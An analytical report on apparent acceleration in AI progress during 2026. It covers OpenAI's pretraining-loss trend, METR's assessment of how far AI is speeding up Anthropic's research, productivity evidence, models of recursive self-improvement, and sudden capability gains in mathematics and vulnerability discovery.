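In *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, Cotra, Denain and Cunningham (2026) analysed the OpenAI record for METR. They plotted the loss of 13 models against release date and fitted a line with one change of slope. The line fit best with the change in February 2026. The loss fell by about 0.022 a year before then and about 0.156 a year afterwards, or 7.1 times as fast. They left OpenAI's unreleased internal model out of the fit.

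The two slopes lead to very different forecasts. The loss would fall from 0.76 to 0.70 in less than five months at the new rate, but would take more than two and a half years to do so at the old one.

However, the ratio depends heavily on which part of the earlier period is used for comparison. The loss fell by 0.08 between GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, which came out within about a year of each other, and then by only 0.008 over the two years from GPT-4 to o3, so an average of 0.022 a year describes neither stretch well. The recent rate is at most about twice the rate between GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, and about 40 times the rate between GPT-4 and o3. "Seven times faster" is a fair summary of the fitted lines, but the earlier decline was not steady.

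The 13 models also provide fewer than 13 independent results. GPT-4o and o1 both have a loss of about 0.904, and o3's is 0.902, which suggests that the three share most of their pretraining. With so few separate base models, a single large training run can strongly influence the slope and the date of the break.

### What the scaling law predicts

The recent fall is surprising because pretraining loss normally improves more and more slowly. Researchers have found that loss falls predictably as developers increase the size of the model, the amount of data and the compute, as Weng (2026), in *Scaling Laws, Carefully*, explains. For compute C, the relationship is

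L = E + k × C^(−a)

Here E is the floor, the part of the loss that no model could remove because the text is not fully predictable. Researchers estimate the constants k and a from experiments. Each tenfold increase in compute shrinks the gap between the loss and the floor by the same percentage, so each increase lowers the loss by less than the one before.

Suppose the loss starts at 1.00, the floor is 0.50 and a is 0.05. Suppose also that effective compute, which includes gains from better algorithms, grows 14-fold a year. The gap between the loss and the floor then shrinks by about 12% a year, so the loss falls from 1.00 to 0.94, 0.88 and 0.84. It falls by less each year (0.062, 0.054 and 0.047), even though compute grows exponentially.

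If effective compute grows g-fold a year, the loss falls each year at a rate of

a × ln g × (L − E)

The last term was smaller in 2026 than before, because the loss was closer to the floor. For the loss to fall seven times as fast under the same law, both ln g and the number of times effective compute doubled each year must have risen more than sevenfold. The industry's trend has been about 3.8 doublings a year. If OpenAI's base models had followed that trend until 2026, they would now need about 27 doublings a year, which is more than a hundred-million-fold growth and more than any plausible combination of chips and algorithms could provide.

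The calculation suggests that OpenAI's base models fell well behind the trend between 2023 and 2025 and then caught up. This fits the record, since GPT-4.5, a larger model than its predecessors, had a clearly lower loss than GPT-4o, but OpenAI's next models did not keep that gain. gw argues that catching up should be the default explanation, and that METR should have included it in its analysis. OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, described a base model codenamed Spud as two years of research producing results at the same time. Spud dates from around March 2026, very close to METR's break. The five or six months between Spud and GPT-6.2 would also have been long enough for another large training run, which outsiders usually estimate takes three or four months.

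The floor makes it hard to be precise about acceleration, and OpenAI does not know where the floor is. If it is 0.40, the fall from 0.91 to 0.76 removed 29% of the remaining gap to the floor. If it is 0.60, the same fall removed 48%. OpenAI expects progress to look slower on the chart as models approach the floor, even though each small improvement may then reflect a larger gain in ability. A straight line in loss is therefore not a natural baseline for steady progress, unlike a straight line in the logarithm of the time horizon.

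### Doubts about the measurements

The loss also depends on the tokenizer, the software that divides text into tokens, and OpenAI changed tokenizers between GPT-4 and GPT-4o. Suppose a new tokenizer turns 100 tokens of code into 90. If a model predicts the code equally well overall, its total loss is the same but is averaged over fewer tokens, so a loss per token of 0.91 becomes 1.01. Zvi relays a concern that OpenAI's chart may not correct for this.

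If OpenAI made no correction and the new tokenizer produced fewer tokens, the chart understates the progress between GPT-4 and GPT-4o. The old slope would then be too shallow and the sevenfold ratio too high. But a change in 2024 can't explain a steep fall in 2026. Mustafa Suleyman, who leads Microsoft's AI work, suggests reporting loss per byte of text instead, which would make models with different tokenizers comparable.

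OpenAI's small sample of held-out code could make every model's loss too high or too low, but much of that error cancels when the models are compared, because they are all tested on the same code. It would be a bigger problem if later training data contained code very similar to the sample. Newer models would then predict the sample better without being more capable, and their lower loss would look like progress on the chart.

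Zvi also reports a result from Microsoft that counts somewhat against Ord's suspicion of a measurement artefact. With OpenAI's permission, Microsoft tested its base model, MAI-2, on the same data with the same tokenizer. MAI-2's loss was 0.819, close to GPT-5.6 Sol's. Microsoft is much less likely than OpenAI to have trained on OpenAI's private code, so a leak probably does not explain losses around 0.82, though it could still have affected the lower losses.

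A change in training data could also reduce the loss without any leak. If OpenAI used a larger share of high-quality code in 2026, its models would predict company code better even if they improved much less on other text. For this reason, Patel and Han (2026), in *Pretraining progress is mostly coming from data*, compared their models on ten benchmarks instead of by loss. They trained small models using combinations of data and methods from each year between 2019 and 2025. Better data reduced the compute needed for a given result by a factor of 12, compared with 3.7 for better model designs and training methods. Data was therefore the main source of progress at the small scale they tested, which makes it a plausible cause of the 2026 fall in loss.

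Changes in training methods can have the opposite effect and hide progress. *Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal* (Larsen, Lifland and Westover, 2026) gives the example of a developer who trains a model to predict several tokens at once, or to fill in missing ones. The model's loss on next-token prediction would then be a poor guide to its ability. In an extreme case, a capable model that never wrote the letter Z would have infinite perplexity on any text containing that letter.

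A second company's record can help separate general progress from the peculiarities of one test. *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026), which Anthropic's chief science officer Jared Kaplan published in December, shows loss falling over time at Anthropic too. The company used its own measurements, so readers can compare the shapes of the two curves but not their levels.

OpenAI's results over the next year should show whether the 2026 fall in loss was mostly catching up. If it was, the decline should slow once the company has used up its backlog of research and spare compute. If the loss instead keeps falling by 0.156 a year, it will be near 0.60 by late 2027, and a backlog from 2023 to 2025 will no longer be a convincing explanation.

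## Finding out whether AI is speeding up its own development

When a trend steepens, the forecast depends on the cause as much as on the new slope. A new training method speeds up progress until researchers have found most of the gains it offers, and then the old rate may return. Help from AI, however, can grow as the models improve. On METR's graph of AECI, Anthropic's models now gain about 29 points a year, compared with about 15 before. If the cause fades after a year and the old rate returns, the score will rise by about 44 points over the next two years. If the new rate lasts, it will rise by about 58. If better AI doubles the rate again in the second year, it will rise by about 87. The three forecasts are identical for the first year, so a forecaster who relies on the scores alone can't tell which is right until the second.

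Published scores show how good a model is, but not how much of the research behind it was done by AI. METR needed a company's internal records to find that out.

### METR's assessment of Anthropic

METR staff worked at Anthropic from 12 August to 29 October 2026. The team was equivalent to about two and a half full-time people, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). METR took no payment, but Anthropic gave the team free use of its models, which the team used mostly to analyse data.

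Zvi quotes METR's list of what it saw, which includes benchmark scores for internal models, the history of algorithmic efficiency in pretraining and reinforcement learning, training compute, headcount, code output and spending on AI agents. METR also interviewed about 15 staff members. In a few cases, Anthropic withheld information it considered too sensitive. METR neither asked for nor received access to the unreleased models themselves (Brinsa, 2026, *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted*), so its findings rest on Anthropic's own measurements.

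The internal models added data missing from the public record. The Indian Express lists three unreleased Anthropic models that finished training between July and October. METR could date an internal model by the day most employees got access to it, which is roughly when it could start helping with research.

METR estimated that AECI scores had grown 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, with a 95% interval of 1.5 to 2.8. That interval understates the real uncertainty because it covers only the uncertainty in each model's score. When METR changed its assumption about how task difficulty is distributed, the estimate ranged from 1.1 to 2.9, and Brinsa reports that most of the alternative assumptions fitted the data about equally well.

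Including models from other developers lowered the estimate to 1.4. METR offers two explanations. The scores of Anthropic's earlier models may have been too low, which would exaggerate the later speed-up. Or Anthropic may tune its models to benchmarks less than its competitors do, which would make the competitors' results a poor guide to Anthropic's progress.

METR also based its overall judgement on evidence it could not publish. Most of the team, but not all, concluded that Anthropic was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it did between March 2024 and October 2025. They would not have been surprised if the true figure were closer to 1.3 or 3 times as fast. METR had thought a large acceleration was unlikely, because progress depends heavily on compute and gets harder as researchers use up the easier ideas.

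The finding covers only tasks that a program or a language model can grade. If progress on open-ended work has been slower, "twice as fast" overstates the general speed-up. METR also lists reasons why the estimate might be too low. AECI has sometimes grown more slowly than the models' practical impact, and some growth rates seem to have risen further in recent months.

### Separating AI's help from other causes

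Nobody can rerun Anthropic's year without AI, so METR compared the possible causes indirectly. It confidently ruled out faster growth in training compute. Anthropic's compute was still growing, but growth at an unchanged rate can't explain why scores began to rise faster. This weakens one of the main explanations for Claude Mythos Preview's high scores in April, which is that Anthropic trained it with an unusual amount of compute. An earlier guess in *Over eight months of progress in two* was that Mythos used about 10²⁷ operations, close to the industry's long-run trend but possibly high for Anthropic.

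Hiring is harder to dismiss as a cause of the speed-up. Brinsa reports that one employee told METR it was probably the biggest factor. Another described a way AI could have caused the speed-up, saying that researchers used to skip some experiments because each idea took a day or two to implement, but now tried far more of them with AI's help. Both accounts could be true, and Anthropic's staff did not agree on how much of the acceleration came from AI.

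Anthropic's earlier progress may also have been unusually slow, since its progress on the ECI sped up only in late 2025, well after OpenAI's. Part of Anthropic's acceleration may therefore be a late, one-time gain from methods that OpenAI already had.

METR's best guess is that AI accounted for about 80% of the acceleration by October 2026, a subjective judgement it describes as substantially uncertain. If Anthropic's pace of improvement had doubled, AI would be adding 0.8 times the old pace and everything else 0.2, so without AI the pace would be 1.2 times the old one. If the true speed-up was only 1.3 times, AI would be adding about a quarter of the old pace.

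METR thinks other causes played a large part in late 2025 and that AI's share has grown since. But the estimate of 1.9 comes from a single straight line through the whole year, which assumes a constant pace. If AI's contribution grew during that year, either the other causes shrank at about the same rate, which would be a coincidence, or the true pace kept rising and the scores were too noisy to show it. In the second case, Anthropic would have been improving faster in October than its average for the year. That fits the recent rises METR mentions, but the public data are too sparse to confirm it.

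OpenAI explains its own fast progress in 2026 differently. *Perplexity and Intelligence* attributes the steep fall in the company's pretraining loss more to research and compute than to automation. The two accounts don't necessarily conflict, because OpenAI was describing only pretraining, where the results of a long research programme can arrive all at once, while METR looked at finished models from a different company. But the difference between them is a reason not to apply METR's 80% to the whole industry.

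### What Anthropic withheld

METR gave Anthropic a full report of about 100 pages. Anthropic had the right to remove any non-public information, and it removed most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. METR could say that a redaction affected its conclusions, but not what had been removed. According to Bot Mutiny, the missing material includes estimates of algorithmic progress, key intermediate measures, and details of bottlenecks and forecasts. An outsider would need much of this to calculate whether AI's help is likely to compound.

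Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish accepted that the redactions make METR's work harder to check. In the statement that ETV Bharat published, he argued that the redacted details are commercially sensitive and would show other developers how to go faster. He agreed with many of METR's conclusions, and that AI is speeding up research, but said it was hard to tell by exactly how much. He also promised a report with Anthropic's own analysis.

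His argument about a roadmap is plausible, because knowing which methods work can save a competitor months of failed experiments. It applies less well to summary figures, such as how much faster algorithms improved at each stage of training. METR did not endorse Anthropic's reasoning, and wrote that the public has to rely on its judgement much more than is ideal.

METR disclosed several facts that affect how much to trust that judgement. Before METR had reached a conclusion, Anthropic dropped a planned check of how it divided its compute between capabilities and safety. One team member had declined a job offer from Anthropic, and a colleague without that conflict reviewed the member's work. METR also acknowledged that it could lose access to companies in future if it criticised redactions. That pressure would tend to make an evaluator more lenient, so it does not obviously explain a finding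 that Anthropic's public statements were too cautious.

In a public report in August, Anthropic said AI was making its research significantly faster, but not yet twice as fast. Brinsa writes that the private version put the central estimate just below a twofold speedup. Anthropic thought this estimate was more likely too high than too low, but considered a speedup above twofold plausible. METR calculated a figure of 1.97 from one of the company's leading indicators. KSL's *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, research group says* quotes METR's conclusion that the public report understated the acceleration overall.

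The difference between 1.97 and 2 is far smaller than the error in either number, but crossing a threshold has consequences under Anthropic's safety policy. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agrees with the company that its models of 15 July posed a low risk of catastrophe, but adds that they may already have crossed its early-warning threshold. Ajeya Cotra of METR went further after reading the November assessment, saying in a comment Zvi quotes that Anthropic seemed to have passed its threshold for "dramatic acceleration".

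### What productivity studies add

If AI is speeding up research, individual researchers should be getting more done. The best way to test this is a randomised trial. METR ran one in early 2025 with 16 experienced programmers, who worked on 246 tasks in software projects they knew well. For each task, METR decided at random whether they could use AI. The programmers took 19% longer on tasks where they could use AI, but afterwards they believed it had made them about 20% faster.

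The tools have improved a great deal since, so the slowdown is out of date. METR repeated the experiment with newer tools and published the results in its *February 2026 progress report*. Returning programmers took about 18% less time with AI, with an error range from 38% less to 9% more. New recruits took only about 4% less. METR thought the true benefit was probably larger, because many programmers left out tasks they no longer wanted to do without AI, and those were likely the tasks where AI helped most. A randomised trial needs people who are willing to work without AI, and they become harder to find as AI becomes more useful.

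#### Eight times as much code

Companies' own records avoid this problem, but they measure activity rather than results. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* reports that in the second quarter of 2026 its typical engineer merged eight times as much code a day as in 2024. Output per engineer was flat from 2021 to 2024. It began to rise in 2025, when Claude started running code instead of only suggesting it, and rose faster in 2026, when models began to work alone for longer. Anthropic says the eightfold figure almost certainly overstates the real productivity gain, because it counts lines of code regardless of quality.

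Thomas Kwa of METR asked how much of the gain would remain, given that coding is only part of research. Kwa (2026) concludes that coding agents alone more than double a researcher's output in every standard economic model he tried. He assumes that new code is as good and as concise as old code. Others at METR disagree with his assumptions and conclusion, and Kwa notes that Claude checked the mathematics but no second person did.

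A simple model of this kind shows why that assumption matters. Suppose research output depends on code and other work, and that multiplying code by 8 while other work stays the same multiplies output by 8^a, where a represents how much code matters. If a is one third, output doubles. But if AI also writes twice as many lines as a person would for the same job, the real increase in code is only fourfold, and output rises by a factor of 1.6. If a is one fifth and AI writes no extra lines, output rises by a factor of 1.5. The eightfold figure is good evidence that AI helps, but the size of the benefit depends on how much code matters and how many extra lines AI writes, and nobody has measured either well.

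#### Asking the researchers

Anthropic's staff report much larger gains. *wunan's shortform* relays a survey of heavy users of Claude Opus 4.5, whose median answer was a twofold gain. Staff using Mythos Preview in April 2026 reported a fourfold gain. By October, users of the best internal model reported a gain of about twelvefold. The Indian Express says this was double what staff had reported with Claude Mythos 5 a few months before.

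These numbers are hard to interpret because respondents may be answering different questions. Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* gives one precise definition of a fourfold gain, which is that Anthropic would do equally well without AI if its technical staff could fit four hours of work into every hour, including meetings and thinking as well as coding. Redwood Research thought a gain that large was very unlikely. *My picture of the present in AI*, written just before Anthropic announced Mythos, estimated that AI made research engineering at Anthropic and OpenAI about 1.6 times as fast, up from 1.4 at the start of the year.

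People also tend to compare using AI with doing the same task by hand, which overstates the benefit because they would have skipped many of those tasks without AI. And they remember quick successes more easily than time spent checking the output, which may partly explain why the programmers in the 2025 trial thought AI had sped them up when it had slowed them down.

Survey methods can add further error. METR (2026) had already found that a staff survey used in Anthropic's February risk report provided little evidence about risk. The sample was small, the questions were coarse, and their framing could influence the answers. Anthropic had also counted one missing response as a "no". The twelvefold figure came from informal polls in which staff voted with emoji on Slack, and METR treated it as very loose evidence.

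Even an accurate twelvefold gain would be compatible with a twofold increase in the company's pace. Suppose that making a better model involves a series of steps, and AI makes steps that used to take 55% of the time twelve times as fast. The whole process then takes

0.45 + 0.55/12 ≈ 0.50

of the old time, so it is twice as fast. If those steps took no time at all, the whole process would still be only 2.2 times as fast. Training runs are an obvious example of a step that does not get shorter because a researcher writes code more quickly.

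#### Public research contests

The NanoGPT speedrun is a public contest to train a small language model to a fixed level of performance as quickly as possible. It comes closer to measuring research output directly, because anyone can check a new record. An April 2026 post in METR's *Notes* sorts the improvements into those from people and those from AI agents. METR's August study of discoveries found no clear acceleration in the NanoGPT series, so AI's participation had not yet clearly sped up progress there.

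A list of winning ideas does not show what they cost. In another of METR's notes, Tom Cunningham surveys ways to compare agents with people as spending increases. An expenditure horizon is, roughly, the budget at which an agent and human experts make equal progress. For example, an agent might shorten a training run by 3% for $100 and by 5% for $10,000, with no further gain from spending more. A human team might achieve nothing for $100, 5% for $10,000 and 12% for $100,000. The expenditure horizon is then $10,000. The agent is the better choice below that budget, and the human team is the better choice above it.

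The expenditure horizon matters for whether AI's help can compound. A company whose agents have a low horizon cannot buy a breakthrough by running thousands more copies of them, because the agents stop producing good ideas sooner than people do. If each new model raised the horizon substantially, more of the research budget would be worth spending on AI. That would be better evidence that AI's help is compounding than a rise in lines of code.

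### When the feedback sustains itself

In their note on *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, Whitfill and Cunningham examine whether AI could speed up research enough for the acceleration to sustain itself. Their general condition adds up several effects, but a simpler version uses only r, the number of times research output doubles for each doubling of research input. Output means the efficiency of AI algorithms, and input means the total research effort to date. If r is 2, doubling the total effort makes algorithms four times as efficient. If r is 0.5, total effort has to quadruple to make them twice as efficient.

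In the simplest case, AI does all the research, the stock of chips is fixed, and twice the efficiency means twice as much research per month. Each doubling of efficiency then has two opposite effects:

- The next doubling needs 2^(1/r) times as much new effort as the last one, because the easier ideas are gone.
- Effort arrives twice as fast, because the same chips can run twice as much AI research.

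Dividing the first by the second gives the time for the next doubling compared with the last:

2^(1/r) / 2 = 2^(1/r − 1)

When r is 1.3, the result is 0.85, so each doubling takes 15% less time than the one before. When r is 0.7, the result is 1.35, so each doubling takes 35% longer. The threshold is r = 1, where the doubling time stays constant. In every case in the table, the first doubling takes six months.

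| Doubling | r = 0.7 | r = 1 | r = 1.3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1st | 6.0 months | 6 months | 6.0 months |
| 2nd | 8.1 months | 6 months | 5.1 months |
| 3rd | 10.9 months | 6 months | 4.4 months |
| 4th | 14.6 months | 6 months | 3.7 months |
| 5th | 19.7 months | 6 months | 3.2 months |
| Total for ten doublings | 27 years | 5 years | 2.7 years |

Ten doublings make algorithms about 1,000 times as efficient. With r at 1.3, growth is hyperbolic, and infinitely many doublings would fit into 41 months. A fairly small difference in r changes the time for a thousandfold improvement from under three years to nearly three decades.

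#### Estimates of r

To estimate r, researchers compare how fast a technology improved with how fast the total research effort behind it grew. If algorithms doubled in efficiency 1.4 times in a year while total research effort doubled 1.2 times, r would be about 1.2. The estimates are rough and fall on both sides of the threshold of 1. In 2024, Epoch AI's researchers estimated r at about 0.8 for the chess program Stockfish and above 1 for several other kinds of software. In a 2025 model of AI research, Tom Davidson and Tom Houlden of the research group Forethought used a range from 0.4 to 3.6, with 1.2 in the middle.

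Measuring the inputs is a large part of the difficulty. AI companies have hired more researchers and given them far more computing power at the same time. An analyst who counts only the researchers will credit them with some of the progress that came from extra computing power, and will overestimate r. The efficiency data are uncertain too. Anthropic's internal record of algorithmic progress would help, but it is among the evidence the company removed from METR's report.

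#### Compute for experiments

Researchers also need chips to test their ideas. If the stock of chips is fixed, doubling the amount of AI research does not double useful research, because more ideas compete for the same experiments. Suppose it multiplies useful research by 2^0.6, or about 1.5. The time for the next doubling, compared with the last, becomes

2^(1/r − 0.6)

With r at 1.3, each doubling now takes 12% more time than the last, instead of 15% less. The threshold above which doublings get shorter rises from r = 1 to r = 1/0.6, or about 1.7, which is above the middle of Davidson and Houlden's range.

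Someone who expects strong feedback can reply that better algorithms reduce the compute each experiment needs, so the same chips can run more experiments. Researchers can also test many ideas on small models. This works only if the results also hold for large models, which they did not for the switch to the transformer. Companies can also buy more chips, but growth that depends on those purchases does not count as self-sustaining.

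METR did not find a shortage of experiment compute, training compute, data or algorithmic ideas that would stop further progress in the next 12 months, which is some evidence against a severe bottleneck. But METR says its understanding changed several times as it received more detailed information, and that it isn't confident in its current view. A bottleneck can also go unnoticed until the steps around it speed up.

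#### Tasks that AI cannot yet do

The simple model assumes that AI does all the research, which is not yet true. METR's interviewees said AI was speeding up their work mainly by assisting people. It could not yet make highly significant contributions on its own to the most important parts of model training, although researchers saw early signs that this might soon change.

While people still do part of the work, making AI faster helps less and less. In the example where AI does 55% of the steps, speeding up those steps twelvefold doubled the overall pace. AI's steps then take up only about 9% of the remaining time, so doubling their speed again would raise the pace by only 5%. That is far too little to sustain acceleration with any plausible r. For the feedback to stay strong, AI has to take over more of the steps that people do now.

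We can learn more about the next few years by counting the research tasks AI can complete alone than by surveying people again about how productive they feel. In a comment that Zvi quotes, Benjamin Todd extrapolated Anthropic's internal data on automation and projected that Claude would lead the company's research by mid-2027, with nearly full automation plausible by the end of that year. The projection assumes that the last tasks are no harder to automate than the earlier ones. If the last tasks need the most judgement, the work left to humans could remain the bottleneck for much longer.

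#### A temporary acceleration can still be large

Replacing human researchers with AI can speed up progress even when r is below 1. Suppose algorithms double in efficiency every six months while people do the research. AI then takes over completely and immediately, and provides five times as much research effort. With r at 0.7 and enough chips for experiments, the next doubling takes 1.2 months, and each one after that takes 35% longer than the last. The sixth doubling still takes slightly less than six months. Algorithms become 32 times as efficient in the first year, compared with 4 times at the old rate.

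The acceleration at Anthropic does not show that r is above 1, because AI's share of the research has been rising, and that alone could have steepened the trend. But once automation was nearly complete, the doubling time would keep shrinking only if r was high enough, and would otherwise start growing.

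## When steady progress produces sudden abilities

AI abilities can change suddenly without progress speeding up, because many tasks are all or nothing. A proof fails if any step is false, and an attack that combines several software flaws fails if one of them doesn't work. Suppose a model must get all 100 steps of a task right, and it gets each step right with probability p, regardless of how it does on the others. It then completes the task with probability p^100. At 95% per step, it succeeds less than 1% of the time. At 99% it succeeds 37% of the time, and at 99.9% it succeeds 90% of the time.

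In the table, an imaginary model's error rate halves every year, which is steady exponential progress.

| Year | Errors per 100 steps | Success on 10 steps | Success on 100 steps | Success on 1,000 steps | Length with 50% success |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 8 | 43% | 0.02% | 0% | 8 steps |
| 1 | 4 | 66% | 2% | 0% | 17 steps |
| 2 | 2 | 82% | 13% | 0% | 34 steps |
| 3 | 1 | 90% | 37% | 0.004% | 69 steps |
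| 4 | 0.5 | 95% | 61% | 0.7% | 138 steps |
| 5 | 0.25 | 98% | 78% | 8% | 277 steps |
| 6 | 0.125 | 99% | 88% | 29% | 554 steps |

Someone who tests the model only on the 100-step task would see it fail almost every time in the first two years, then improve from a 2% success rate to 61% in three years. The last column doubles every year, much as METR's time horizon doubles at a roughly constant pace. We would therefore expect a smooth trend in the time horizon while particular tasks go from nearly impossible to routine.

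A forecaster who knew how many steps a task needs could use the error rate to predict the change, but usually nobody knows that number. If the task might need either 100 steps or 1,000, the date when the model passes a 50% success rate is uncertain by more than three years.

Real models can also go back and fix mistakes. If a model gets 95% of steps right the first time and fixes nine out of ten errors, its effective error rate is 0.5%, and it completes the 100-step task 61% of the time instead of less than 1%. A model that learned to check its work could improve this much without getting better at the individual steps.

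Steady progress can also produce a sudden ability when several conditions must all hold at once. In May 2026 OpenAI (2026) announced that one of its models had disproved the unit distance conjecture, a limit Paul Erdős proposed in 1946 on how many pairs among n points in a plane can be exactly one unit apart. The mathematician Thomas Bloom, in *Remarks on the disproof of the unit distance conjecture* (2026), lists what a person would have needed to find the disproof, including spending a lot of time on the problem and seriously trying to disprove the conjecture, even though Erdős had often said he believed it. If there were four such conditions and a researcher had a 20% chance of meeting each, the chance of meeting all four would be 0.16%. Raising each chance to 60% would raise the chance of meeting all four to 13%, about 80 times as high.

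### The debate over emergent abilities

Researchers argued about sudden gains of this kind in 2022 and 2023. *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models* (Wei et al., 2022) defined an ability as emergent if smaller models lack it and larger ones have it, so nobody could predict it by extrapolating from the smaller models. Scores on three-digit addition, for example, stayed close to zero as models grew and then rose steeply.

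In *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?*, Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo (2023) replied that most of these jumps came from the scoring. If a four-digit answer earns a point only when every digit is correct, a model that gets each digit right half the time scores 6%, and one that gets each digit right 90% of the time scores 66%. When the researchers gave partial credit for nearly correct answers, the same models improved smoothly. More than 92% of the emergent abilities they examined in a large collection of benchmarks appeared under two scoring rules, both all-or-nothing.

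Later experiments supported part of each argument. *Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective* (Du et al., 2024) compared models by pretraining loss instead of size. On some tests, models did no better than guessing until their loss fell below a certain value, and then began to improve. This pattern remained on multiple-choice tests even with smoother metrics, so the choice of metric can't explain every jump.

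All-or-nothing scoring is right for someone who needs a working proof, and the jump is real whatever a smoother score would show. Partial credit is still useful because it can give early warning of the jump. In the table above, the error rate falls eightfold before the model passes the 100-step task even half the time. A forecaster can see this decline by recording how far the model gets in its failed attempts.

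### Does a given loss bring a given ability?

Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, describes such a jump in the company's *Perplexity and Intelligence*. He writes that staff had been giving OpenAI's models open mathematical problems for more than a year, and that groundbreaking results began when they switched to a model with a pretraining loss of about 0.76. He links earlier abilities to higher losses, with fluent conversation at about 0.99 and useful step-by-step reasoning at about 0.91.

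Pachocki says it was not at all clear beforehand that these abilities would appear at these values. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a longtime writer on AI risk, went further in a comment that Zvi quotes, saying nobody on Earth had predicted which ability would appear at which value. Pachocki still guesses that more transformative abilities will appear at a loss of about 0.68 to 0.70, but he does not know what they will be and warns that OpenAI may not be testing for them. At the 2026 pace, loss would fall from 0.76 to 0.70, the top of that range, in less than five months.

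Zvi accepts Pachocki's account of what happened but objects that lower loss may not have caused it. At OpenAI, models' loss, training methods and mathematical ability all improved over the same period. Any two things that improve over time will be correlated, even if neither affects the other. To test whether lower loss was the cause, we need models whose ability is higher or lower than we would expect from their loss.

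The unit distance problem is one such case. Mediafax's *OpenAI susține că a rezolvat o problemă matematică* reports on a November study in *PNAS* in which another model, GPT-5.5 Pro, reproduced the disproof by itself in eight attempts. Zvi reads OpenAI's chart as placing GPT-5.5 close to GPT-4.5, whose loss was 0.876. If the Pro version uses the same base model, a model with a loss far above 0.76 could find a major result given several tries.

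A second case involves Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro. *Stellar Colosseum* (2026) describes a system in which many AI agents work on a problem over successive rounds and pass on their partial results and failed attempts. The system's developers ran Gemini on the unit distance problem for 15 rounds without internet access, and the resulting 22-page draft had the same central structure as OpenAI's solution. However, the developers already knew that the conjecture was false. If their instructions revealed this, the agents did not have to meet one of Bloom's hardest conditions.

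Both cases suggest that models could already find such results occasionally, or with a lot of computation, before their loss reached 0.76. The success rate then probably rose far enough for people to notice, as the arithmetic of multi-step tasks would predict. Du and colleagues found the same link between loss and ability in models of different sizes, which is still a reason to think that loss matters. But OpenAI's GPT-4o and o3 had nearly the same loss and very different abilities, so low loss is not enough. There is good reason to test models more widely as their loss approaches 0.68 to 0.70, but that range is not a reliable guide to when a particular ability will arrive.

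#### Counting the failures

Announcements of solved problems also leave out how many problems the models failed to solve. *FrontierMath Erdős* (Adamczewski and Bloom, 2026) fixed its list of problems in advance. Bloom chose 68 conjectures from the 652 Erdős problems that were still open, looking for ones whose solution would merit a paper in a high-level journal. Five AI models had up to $300 and 72 hours to prove or disprove each conjecture, and had to write the proof in Lean, a language that lets a program check every step.

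GPT-6 Astra solved two of them (3%), and the other four models solved none. The score may understate the models' mathematical ability, because a model can find a correct argument and then fail to write it in Lean. A rise from 0% to 3% would hardly be visible on a chart, but here it represents two results that experts had failed to find, at a cost of no more than $300 each.

An Ars Technica article from June 2026, which SoylentNews (2026) reposted, makes a similar point about the unit distance result. Three years earlier, language models had struggled with arithmetic. In 2025 they began to do very well in school mathematics competitions, and by January 2026 they were contributing to research with substantial human help. The article therefore presents a complete proof of a famous result as the next step in a progression. A mathematician who followed only research results would have seen no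 progress for most of that time, then a sudden success.

### Which kinds of discovery have sped up

If different tasks have different thresholds, AI should change some fields abruptly while leaving others almost untouched. Tom Cunningham and Nate Rush found this pattern in METR's August 2026 survey of public discoveries. The sharpest rise was in software vulnerabilities, flaws that an attacker could use. The fourth column compares the yearly rate in 2026 with the total for 2025.

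| Software | Found in 2025 | Found in 2026 | Change in yearly rate | 2026 finds credited to AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| cURL | 9 | 36 by 24 June | 8 times | 15 |
| OpenSSL | 6 | 39 by 5 August | 11 times | 18 |
| Firefox | 210 | 342 by 4 August | 2.8 times | 37 |
| Microsoft products | 1,243 | 1,927 by 11 August | 2.5 times | 26 |

The credits don't reliably show AI's share of the finds. For cURL, 14 of the 15 credits name a company that works on AI security rather than the method used. Microsoft credits AI with only 1.3% of its finds, but said in July that AI was helping defenders discover more problems.

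The number of flaws that attackers use has grown much more slowly. The security company VulnCheck found that this number rose by 10% in the first half of 2026 compared with the previous six months, while published flaws rose by 45%. Attacks often come months or years after a flaw is found, so this difference may not last.

METR found a likely acceleration in mathematics, but it was hard to measure. Researchers posted 377 combinatorics papers in January and 743 in July, but the number of papers is a poor measure of their value. METR also looked at five established lists of open problems and found three problems that people had solved with AI in 2026. One was the Jacobian conjecture, which is on mathematician Stephen Smale's 1998 list. This is weak evidence of a faster rate because the lists are short and solutions are rare. Erdős's much longer list seems to show a clear increase in solutions,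 but the dates of many are uncertain.

None of the seven series on optimisation showed a clear acceleration. The chess program Stockfish has gained about 50 points a year on the standard Elo rating scale since 2013, and the only contribution credited to a language model was a 0.6% increase in speed. Gurobi, a program that solves planning and scheduling problems, became 13%, 8.6%, 13.1% and 0.6% faster in its annual releases between 2022 and 2025. In a contest to train a small image classifier as quickly as possible, an AI system cut the record time by about 23%, a reduction that is not unusually large for the contest.

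METR suggests several possible reasons for the difference between fields. People may have spent far more on AI searches for vulnerabilities, or AI companies may be keeping their algorithmic discoveries secret. How each series counts success probably matters too. Large programs contain many undiscovered flaws, and finding any of them adds to the total. A model with a 0.1% chance of finding a flaw per attempt has about a 5% chance of finding at least one in 50 independent attempts. If the chance per attempt rises to 5%, the chance of finding at least one rises to about 92%.

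A record, by contrast, changes only when someone beats the best result so far. An AI system could improve from very poor to nearly as good as the leading experts without changing the record.

### The matrix-multiplication exponent

One of METR's seven flat series was the matrix-multiplication exponent, ω. Multiplying two n-by-n grids of numbers takes about n³ operations by the school method, and about n^ω by the best possible method for very large n. Mathematicians lowered the known upper limit on ω from 2.8074 in 1969 to 2.3755 in 1990. Six improvements after 2010 lowered it by only 0.0024 in total, to 2.371339 in 2024. Humans proved every step, and METR wrote in August 2026 that there was no sign of acceleration.

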